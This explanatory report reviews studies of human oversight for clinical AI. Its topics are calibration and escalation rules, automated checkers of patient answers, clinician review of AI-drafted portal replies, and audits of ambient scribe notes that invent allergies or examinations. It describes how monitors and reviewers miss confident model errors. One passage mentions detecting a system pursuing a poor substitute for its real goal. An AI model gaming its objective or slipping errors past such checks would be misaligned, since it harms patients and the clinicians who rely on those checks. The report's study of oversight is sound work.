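Developers can also train a classifier, a small separate program that estimates the probability from the model's internal activity. Strong, Men and Noble (*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, 2025) did this with a language model that reads reports of spinal scans. They averaged the 5,120 numbers in the network's final layer over all the words of its answer, then trained the classifier to predict from these averages whether the patient had a disorder. The method requires reports with known answers and access to the model's internals, which commercial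 suppliers often withhold.

Whichever method a developer uses, the estimate should be well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. About 80% of the reports to which a model gives a 0.8 probability of disease should turn out to show disease. Poor calibration makes the cost rule unreliable. If the true chance of error about lunch is 0.3 but the model puts it at 0.05, the expected cost of judging comes out as 0.5 instead of 3, and the system skips a question it should have asked.

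### Why rare conditions distort calibration

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence. For each group it takes the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of patients who actually have the condition. It then averages these gaps, giving each group a weight in proportion to its size:

**calibration error = sum of (group's share of all predictions × group's gap)**

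When a condition is rare, most predictions fall into the low-probability group, which dominates the average calibration error. Suppose a model is used on 1,000 patients' reports. It gives 950 of them a 2% chance of disease, and 2% of those patients have it, so the gap is zero. It gives the other 50 a 90% chance, but only 60% of those patients have the disease, a gap of 0.3. The calibration error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is very low even though the model is badly overconfident about the patients it rates as likely to be ill.

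Strong and colleagues proposed a measure that gives 70% of the weight to group size and divides the other 30% equally among the groups. In this example the error rises to 0.7 × 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.056. In their own data, where about 95% of the labels were negative, the trained classifier's error rose from 0.01 to 0.08. The model's stated confidence had much higher errors on both measures, at 0.27 and 0.23.

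The 30% is a matter of judgement, and a group with few patients gives only a rough estimate of its gap. A hospital checking a model for a rare disease would still learn more from that estimate than from a precise average over healthy patients.

### Passing on a case with guidance

Most systems that defer uncertain cases send a reviewer only the case. Strong and colleagues' system, which they call guided deferral, also sends the model's estimated probability, its main reason for a diagnosis of the disorder and its main reason against one. The aim is to give the reviewer something like a colleague's opinion.

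One study used 100 reports of lower-back scans to check for three types of narrowing at six levels of the spine, which gave 1,800 yes-or-no questions. The system defers a case to a person when the probability of narrowing is too close to 0.5. It therefore treats a probability of 0.1 as just as certain as 0.9, which is reasonable only if a missed disorder and a false alarm do equal harm. Under a rule that weighs the harm of each error, a 10% chance of missing something serious could be enough to escalate.

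In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders judged the 30 predictions the system was least certain about, roughly 5% of the test set. Each participant answered first. If the answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the guidance and could reconsider. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they outperformed the model. They were also more likely to change their minds when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they did not simply defer to it.

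This design protected participants from automation bias, because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. A radiologist who received the case and the guidance together would not have this protection. The pilot also had no comparison group that was told to reconsider without guidance, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant saw no guidance and had no reason to reconsider. The pilot did not test human review of the other 95% of predictions, which such a system would handle without a person.

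### Rules and checkers that work whatever the model's confidence

A fixed rule escalates certain cases however confident the model is. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* combines such rules with uncertainty thresholds for medication instructions. The system escalates contradictions, missing warnings and text that is too hard for a patient with a cognitive impairment to read. It records which signal triggered the review, which passage it concerned and what kind of reviewer is needed. Supervisors monitor how often the system escalates and how often reviewers overrule it, then adjust the thresholds. The researchers have built the system but report no user study.

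Fixed rules suit dangers so serious that even a small chance of error justifies a call. With the invented figures for the stove, escalating is better than letting the model judge whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. Few models are calibrated well enough to tell a 3% chance of error from an 8% chance, so it may be safer to escalate every unclear answer about the stove, just as a service might escalate every message that mentions suicide. But broad rules produce many false alarms, which can lead to alert fatigue.

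An automated checker uses other models to inspect an answer before the patient sees it. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model sorts each patient's question by risk. If important facts are missing, the small model asks multiple-choice questions about matters such as pregnancy, age and symptom severity. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions suited to the risk.

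Two checkers rate the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for invented or illogical content. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it rewrites the answer up to three times, then blocks it and may tell the patient to consult a health professional. The whole process takes about 14 seconds on average.

On 466 questions designed to provoke unsafe replies, the sorting and screening step cut the share of unsafe answers from 19.7% to 2.8%. Prescription requests remained the weakest category, with 11.3% of answers still unsafe. In each of three tests, the full system released at least 98.7% of answers, and Nasarian and colleagues count all of these as safe and reliable. But that figure relies on scores from the same checkers that decided what to release, so it doesn't account for errors the checkers missed.

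A separate test suggests that the checkers miss a fair number of errors. The checker for invented content achieved an AUROC of 77% on 200 medical questions with true and false answers, which means it would rate a false answer as riskier than a true one about 77% of the time. It was weakest on false statements that sounded plausible, which patients are also least likely to notice.

Blocking an answer also differs from escalating the case. A patient who reads "consult a health professional" must arrange the contact, and no staff member learns of the problem. In the researchers' main example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin, and the system directs her to her obstetrician or midwife. That is safe, but doctors recommend low-dose aspirin to some pregnant women at high risk of pre-eclampsia. A clarification prompt asking whether a doctor had prescribed the aspirin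 would have been useful.

Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a system that combines several triggers to call for human help without waiting for a person to notice a problem. One layer would measure the model's uncertainty, and another would check whether its output fits the context and can be explained. A third would look for ethical problems and for signs that the system was pursuing a poor substitute for its real goal. The last would adjust the rules and keep a human in command. Roy presents the design and its mathematics but leaves testing in clinical settings to later work, so it is not yet known whether the layers would catch errors that simpler methods miss or only produce more alerts.

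### Models that are confidently wrong

A system that escalates only when the model is uncertain will never escalate a confident mistake. This is a serious weakness because such mistakes are common. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites two relevant studies from 2026. Cocchieri and colleagues found that current models often commit to an answer even when they have an explicit option to abstain. Machcha and colleagues found that a model can be good at diagnosis without being good at recognising when to abstain.

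Repeating the question does not solve the problem of confident errors, because a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time. Better calibration helps only on average. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong in one of every hundred answers it gives with 99% confidence, and the confidence score does not identify which one. Sometimes the input itself is wrong, as when a person with dementia insists that the stove is off when it is on.

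Evidence from outside the model's answer offers better protection. A rule that compares a written dose with the prescription record will catch a mismatch even when the model's confidence is high. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity may also help, because its estimate can differ from the one the model writes. In Strong and colleagues' data, the two estimates were only moderately correlated (0.53), and combining them classified reports more accurately than using either alone. A second language model is a less independent check, since it may have absorbed the same falsehoods from similar text.

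No combination of triggers will catch every error, so staff should also review a random sample of the cases that the system did not escalate. If 1% of those cases are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This review would come too late for most of the affected patients, and it works only if the reviewers recognise the errors. But it can show a hospital that its model is making confident mistakes, and the hospital can then add a rule or lower the escalation threshold so that similar cases go to a person.

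## Draft replies to patients that a clinician edits before sending

When a language model drafts replies to patients' messages, hospitals usually have a clinician review every reply, so they don't have to decide when to escalate. The patient writes through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's record system. The model drafts a reply using the message and information from the patient's record. The clinician sees the draft alongside two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". A clinician who starts with the draft can edit it or send it unchanged.

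*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, seven of them in working record systems. All seven used software from Epic, the largest US supplier of these systems, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the drafts. Hospitals want the help because patients are sending more messages, 153% more in 2025 than in 2020 according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026).

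### Errors that doctors sent to patients in a simulation

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes. The physicians edited each draft as they saw fit and then "sent" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

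- a typing error in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed any given error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent any given faulty draft unedited. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, so *d*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, was about one third.

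In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, and 75% considered them safe to use.

The physicians worked in a simulation without the patients' full charts. A chart might have helped them spot the wrong drug name, but it would have helped less in the child's case, because the symptoms were textbook signs of ketoacidosis. A more serious limitation is that no group answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, so the study cannot show how many were misled by the draft. Experiments with deliberately wrong diagnostic advice test this more directly.

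The share of faulty drafts, 4 in 18, was also artificial. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were good. If so, doctors might be even less watchful in a clinic where errors are rarer.

### How a draft shapes the final reply

An earlier experiment by Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, compared replies written with and without drafts. Six cancer doctors each answered 26 messages from fictional patients on their own, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 new messages without knowing where the drafts came from.

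| Reply | Average length | Reading ease (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 34 words | 67 |
| GPT-4 draft | 169 words | 45 |
| Draft edited by a doctor | 160 words | 46 |

The doctors also kept most of the drafts' content. The researchers sorted the content into ten categories and found no significant difference between the drafts and the edited replies. Doctors working alone more often told patients to come in or said what they themselves would do next. The edited replies contained more general education and self-care advice. They were also less likely to recommend urgent evaluation, though this difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

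Drafts made the doctors' replies more alike. When two doctors answered the same message, their agreement on content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could help patients if the draft is sound, but a bad draft would lead every doctor toward the same mistake. The doctors judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes. In 12 of 156 ratings (7.7%), they thought the draft could cause severe harm or death if a doctor sent it unedited.

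Studies in working clinics have since found signs of the same influence. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that physicians with access to drafts sent significantly longer replies. Hu and colleagues describe examples from that study in which physicians kept the model's pleasantries but changed the substance. In a hospital that does not work in English, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it in the final message. These studies don't show whether the retained text was right, but they suggest that clinicians who accept a draft rarely rewrite it substantially.

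### Questions missing from the drafts

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts with replies that clinicians at a rural US health system wrote themselves. The Dartmouth researchers matched patients' messages with clinicians' replies from a set of 610,000 portal messages, forming 146,000 conversations. They used about 144,000 of these for training and tested the models on 700 messages, 100 of which were partly synthetic.

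The researchers tested three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS). To protect patients' privacy, they gave the larger models only the partly synthetic messages. No clinician edited the drafts, so the study estimates the editing needed but does not measure how long it would take.

A judging program looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the model's draft. It calculated *P*, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *R*, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The score combines the two:

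**score = 2PR/(P + R)**

Suppose a clinician would keep two of a draft's ten sentences, and the clinician's own reply has five sentences, including those two. Then *P* is 0.2, *R* is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27. Gemini had the best average score, 0.26, when its prompt described the themes of a good reply. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing.

That interpretation assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much work as writing one. The score also falls when clinicians disagree about how to answer. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24, so the best model was about as close to a given clinician as a colleague was. The cancer doctors stopped editing GPT-4's drafts before they matched what the doctors would have written alone, so real clinicians would probably edit less than the score implies. Some of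 the changes the cancer doctors skipped might have mattered.

The content of the drafts is more informative than the overall score. The table gives the share of replies that contained each element. The three small models wrote the drafts, first with a basic prompt, then with the prompt describing the themes, and finally after training on examples of better and worse replies.

| Element | Clinicians | Basic prompt | Prompt with themes | Extra training |
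|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% | 31% |

With a basic prompt, the models gave explanations and advice where clinicians often asked questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

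The gap may be smaller in everyday practice. For two of the three test sets, paid clinicians wrote the replies with the list of themes in front of them, which included questions about symptoms and medication. Busy clinicians probably ask such questions less often. Even so, reviewers easily overlook a missing question. With the themes in the prompt, the models asked more questions but still offered an assessment in nearly every draft, often before the patient could answer.

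### Time saved and time lost

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) at New York University (NYU) studied the activity logs of 75 health workers over about ten months. The staff started with the draft in 19.4% of cases. Their median response time was about 7% shorter with a draft (331 seconds) than without one (355 seconds), according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

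This finding is compatible with Dartmouth's because the NYU staff chose which drafts to use and presumably picked the good ones, whereas the Dartmouth score covers every draft. This selection also makes the time saving uncertain, because staff may have used drafts mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway.

Reading unused drafts also takes time. The NYU staff passed over about four drafts for each one they used, so a saving of 24 seconds would disappear if they spent more than about six seconds reading each unused draft. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The researchers could not tell how often staff read the drafts they did not use. The software also drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages received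 no reply.

Other studies found similar trade-offs. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, average use of the drafts was no higher than 20%, and reply times did not change significantly. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one of those pilots, which found no time saving but lower scores for workload and exhaustion. In the study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, clinicians used drafts in 58% of cases and wrote faster when they did, but they spent longer reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. A later and broader review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, covers 35 studies of AI drafts and also reports low use in live pilots, inconsistent time savings and a near-universal need for edits.

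More recent results are no clearer. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports on a study that linked drafts to faster replies but linked adopting the drafting tool to longer turnaround times. Clinicians' after-hours work did not fall. Staff may answer faster when a draft suits the message and lose time when it does not, which could explain these results.

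*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while frequent edits about scheduling took the most time in total. A hospital could probably remove many of the scheduling edits by giving the model access to the appointment calendar, which would leave clinicians more time for interpretation, where a mistake could do more harm.

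### What an edit rate can and cannot show

Hospitals can easily measure how often clinicians change a draft, and by how much. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suggested monitoring both the model and its users by tracking edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn the draft into the final message. In support of this idea, the doctors in their study made larger changes to drafts they considered harmful. But the doctors could react only to dangers they had noticed, and they also edited more when they believed AI had written the draft.

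Biro and colleagues' results show that edit rates can be misleading, because they count physicians as active reviewers even when their edits leave an error in the draft. At least 13 physicians missed each error, but no more than nine sent the faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft without correcting the mistake.

| What the clinician did | If the draft was right | If the draft was wrong |
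|---|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | Checked it and agreed, or did not read it | Missed the error, or did not read it |
| Edited it | Adjusted the style, or introduced a mistake | Fixed the error, or changed something else |

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) sensibly list edit distance and acceptance rate as measures of user preference, separate from accuracy. To measure accuracy, they propose that experts check a sample of outputs for factual errors.

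Timing can help identify drafts that were sent unread. At 240 words a minute, a clinician would need about 42 seconds to read one of GPT-4's 169-word drafts, so someone who sends it after five seconds cannot have read it all. A longer delay is weak evidence that the clinician read the draft, since they may have been on the phone. Reading the draft matters legally in California, where the rule on disclosing AI use exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

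*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), a survey of clinicians about AI-drafted clinical documents, found an average self-reported verification rate of 70%. Respondents who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had seen errors checked more. The survey could not distinguish carelessness from a reasonable decision to concentrate on the riskiest passages.

### The time cost of checking everything

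Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, designed a system to make it as easy as possible for physicians to check a draft in full. It drafts reports for patients with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure, explaining how well they have kept to their treatment and what to do next. Each passage appears beside a chart of the data behind it, so the physician can compare the two without opening another screen. The draft states when data are missing. If a patient has skipped a critical task such as a daily blood pressure check, a fixed rule marks the case as urgent.

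Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 represented their usual manual work. They found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. Despite the light editing, they reported no significant time saving, with an average rating of 4.79 on the same scale. Writing a report manually typically took at least 15 minutes.

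Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The physicians remained responsible for every sentence, so they had to check the correct ones as well as the wrong ones. The evidence is thin, because the researchers asked the three physicians to rate the time saved instead of measuring it. One thought the system was slower than manual work, another found no difference, and the third leaned towards a small saving. The researchers also did not plant any errors, so the study cannot show whether the physicians' careful reading would have caught them.

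The same problem arises with portal messages, where the doctor's own reply may be very short. At 40 words a minute, a doctor could type a 34-word reply in 51 seconds. Reading the 169-word draft would take 42 seconds, so using it would save time only if checking its facts and editing it took less than nine. These speeds are illustrative, and the 51 seconds leaves out any time the doctor needs to decide what to write. Still, a clinic that reports a large time saving on brief replies should ask whether its staff still check the drafts.

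Drafts can save more time on longer documents, which take much longer to type than to read. Clinicians then spend their time verifying the draft, such as by looking up a dose or finding a test result. Charts placed beside the text can reduce the searching, but clinicians still have to think about each claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest that physicians could use the model's confidence to decide what to check. That would save time, but it would also direct attention away from the model's confident mistakes.

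### Remedies

No published study appears to have tested whether highlighting risky passages in portal drafts helps clinicians catch errors. Highlighting could draw attention to a wrong dose, but clinicians might then skim everything else. It would also work poorly for omissions, such as a question the model should have asked, because there is no text to highlight.

Planting test errors in live drafts also seems to be untested for portal messages, although Biro and colleagues planted errors in their simulation. A clinic could occasionally insert known mistakes and count how many its staff corrected, while software blocked any faulty message before it reached a patient. If staff caught 12 of 30 planted errors, the estimate of *d* would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 58%. A manager would learn more from even this rough estimate than from an edit rate. However, clinicians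 might resent the tests, and each one would take time from real patients.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested an automated checker on past messages. The checker used a language model to compare each draft with up to five similar messages and the replies clinicians had sent. A physician independently reviewed 100 of the drafts and identified 102 specific errors. The checker found 59 of these, compared with 30 without past replies to consult. It also raised 75 errors that the physician had not identified. More than half of its warnings would therefore have been false by the physician's standard, enough to risk alert fatigue. It often missed violations of local procedures, some of which the hospital had never written down.

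The Stanford team also used the checker to compare the drafts that clinicians used with those they discarded. Used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and discarded drafts 0.69, which suggests that clinicians reject many of the bad drafts outright. Obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's data, were less common in the used drafts, but missed escalations and missing advice on when to seek further help were slightly more common. This is consistent with the simulation, where doctors overlooked omissions, but the evidence is weak because the used drafts contained only 36 errors and the differences were about one percentage point or less.

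Better models can reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate draft replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a five-point scale, average quality ratings were 2.95 for Epic's drafts, 4.27 for those from a hospital-managed system using GPT-4.1, and 4.39 for those from one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing drafts from the hospital-managed systems. The researchers did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. A hospital that switched models would still need to test its reviewers, since clinicians who rarely see a bad draft may be less likely to notice one.

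## Care records drafted from recordings and signed by staff

A clinician who signs the note of a consultation has to compare it with a conversation that is already over, whereas the patient's message is still on the screen when a clinician edits a drafted reply.

An ambient scribe records the conversation on a phone or computer and uses speech-recognition software to turn the recording into a transcript. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, following a template that typically has headings for the patient's account, the physical examination, the clinician's assessment and the plan. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the note. Some scribes work inside the hospital's record system, as Preston and colleagues explain, while others are separate apps from which staff copy the note.

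Errors can arise at every step. The software may transcribe a drug's name incorrectly, or the model may misinterpret a correct transcript. A template with a heading for the examination may also lead the model to describe one that never took place.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave three commercial scribe products the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. These were 57 recorded UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote. Two products used the audio. The third used the transcript and produced two versions of each note, for a total of 565 notes across all three products.

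AI models did most of the error checking. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the last. It then discarded the possible errors it rated unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed the rest, with instructions to reject a possible error if rejecting it was at all defensible. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

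| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Twelve searches of every note | 13,678 possible errors |
| After discarding the unimportant ones | 5,898 possible errors |
| After the review by two models | 618 verified errors |
| Notes with at least one verified error | 177 of 565 (31.3%) |

Several searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The duplicates do not affect the share of notes with an error, which ranged from 21% to 42% across the three products. Thirty of the scripts contained details that scribes tend to mishandle, but these did not inflate the result, since 18% of the notes on those scripts had a verified error, compared with 43% of the notes on the recorded UK consultations.

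The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, yet one note recorded an aspirin allergy. A hospital that relied on this note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. The scribes also made up patients' names and sexes when the recording did not include them, and one note gave a patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

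Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one case the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, and the note still described a rash under an examination heading. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations. They could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the other consultations were also remote. Other notes recorded planned work as done, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book.

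None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the patient's name and sex. When the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems. Composo stands to gain if hospitals conclude that scribes make many mistakes and that a clinician's signature is not enough protection. The audit did not use the company's products, and the team published its prompts, findings and the supporting passages from the transcripts. It did not publish the scribes' notes because of the scribe products' terms of service.

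Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 possible errors in their samples that the models had rejected. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept anything presented as an error.

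The audit did not include notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether scribes make records worse. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), examined the clinician-written notes that accompany the UK and US consultations. The UK notes averaged 10.7 significant discrepancies with their transcripts, and the US notes 7.1. That count used a different standard, so the figures are not comparable with the 31.3%, but they show that a signed human note is an imperfect benchmark.

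### How the standard changes the count

To measure the effect of the strict instruction, Fox and colleagues took 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with a lenient instruction. The model now had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
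|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The figure of one note in three therefore counts errors that remained after a determined attempt to rule them out. Almost every note contained something a careful editor would change. People disagree about what counts as an error, so neither figure is the true error rate. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged mistakes in notes were genuine, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

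Error rates also depend on the unit of counting. In a vendor-affiliated study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. That amounts to about 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omissions per note, though the percentages sound very low. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates should therefore ask what each one counted and how strictly.

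The three-scribe audit probably missed many omissions because of its strict standard. Omissions made up 23% of its verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The two models upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can settle a possible fabrication by checking the transcript, but can usually argue that an omitted fact did not need to be in the note.

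### Why omissions are hard for a signer to catch

A note doesn't show what it leaves out, so to catch an omission the clinician has to remember what was said or replay the recording. Replaying a ten-minute consultation at normal speed takes another ten minutes, which could easily cancel out the time saved by not writing the note.

Clinicians also cannot treat everything missing from a note as a mistake. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average consultation contained 110 sentences and the average note 29, so even a good note leaves out most of what people said. The signer has to pick out the few omissions that matter. The doctors in the study found 286 omissions that could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 84 inventions that could have done so.

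Repetition within a note can hide an omission. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their test notes appeared in more than one place. In one of their examples, the examination section no longer records an abnormal finding, but the clinician's assessment still mentions it. Someone reading the assessment could easily assume the examination section is complete.

The evidence on how often clinicians miss omissions is mixed. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual mistakes. In a pilot they also cite, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%, close to the 15.4% in the three-scribe audit. So clinicians can notice some omissions when researchers ask them to look. But in a vendor's study, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an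 automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have applied a stricter standard.

A signer's job also affects whether they can check a note. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a particular person must verify and correct an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. The term applies only if that lack prevents the person from finding a problem, correcting it or passing it to someone who can, so a heavy workload or an AI error alone is not enough.

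The test case is the discharge of a newborn from intensive care, where the relevant knowledge is spread across records, several professions, bedside observations and the family. Suppose a nurse has to sign an AI-drafted summary that describes the parents as able to manage a feeding tube, but only a night-shift colleague has watched them do it. The day nurse can check the medication list against the record, but not the sentence about the tube. If the nurse can phone the colleague and delay the discharge, the arrangement may still work. Otherwise, the signature adds no protection against an error in that sentence.

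Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 Reddit threads, most of the relevant ones about nursing and discharge in general, and drew their main findings on AI documentation from four. They did not observe any AI-assisted discharges or examine discharge documents. Contributors to those four threads described faster drafting but also the work of checking sources and correcting the text. The study is more useful for finding weak points in a proposed system than for estimating how common they are. A hospital could apply it to each part of a note separately, since the same person may be able to verify one part but not another.

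### What staff say about checking

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK body that studies the social effects of AI, conducted 39 interviews about transcription tools in social care, mostly with social workers. One of the researchers presented the results at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Councils and suppliers expected social workers to correct the output, but there was little agreement on what this involved. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some of the social workers spent hours checking.

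The most serious error interviewees described was an account of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed it before the record reached the council's system. Interviewees also described wrong or misspelled names, and details about pets or the weather that crowded out a child's distress at the parents' arguments. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

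No interviewee reported leaving an AI error in their own records, but some worried about apparent AI errors in their colleagues' records. Some errors therefore probably get through, and staff may overestimate how well they check. The institute could not estimate how often errors get through, partly because councils had mostly evaluated time savings.

At the same webinar, a director of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, said that staff there must edit every note and take responsibility for it. Managers then check that records are personal to the child and do not look AI-written. This check may improve the style, but a manager who did not hear the conversation is unlikely to notice a missing fact. The director also compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist, which could mislead staff because a typist may mishear a word but is unlikely to invent an account of suicidal thoughts.

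The public appears to value the check. In a survey experiment presented at the webinar, carers in England rated a social care assessment much lower when the description did not mention that a social worker had checked the AI summary.

Doctors may want to leave the checking to one colleague. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten interns (first-year doctors) in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. The interns stressed that someone must review the notes before use, and had seen errors such as "axial dressing" for Aquacel, a wound dressing. One suggested that a single intern could check and print the notes while the others did more urgent work. This would save time but weaken the check whenever that intern had not been at the bedside. Another thought a few typing errors, even if left uncorrected,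 were better than illegible handwriting.

Nurses in Tianjin described a similar burden when they checked a chatbot's answers that patients had already received. For *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a hospital for blood diseases, where patients had put questions to the chatbot during a six-month trial. The nurses read the conversations and corrected the answers where necessary. They spent less time repeating the same explanations, but all of them felt they were still responsible for the quality of the information. One worried that if nurses forgot to check, patients would be left with wrong information. A junior nurse felt unprepared to judge whether the answers were correct, and Atiku and colleagues warn about this lack of knowledge.

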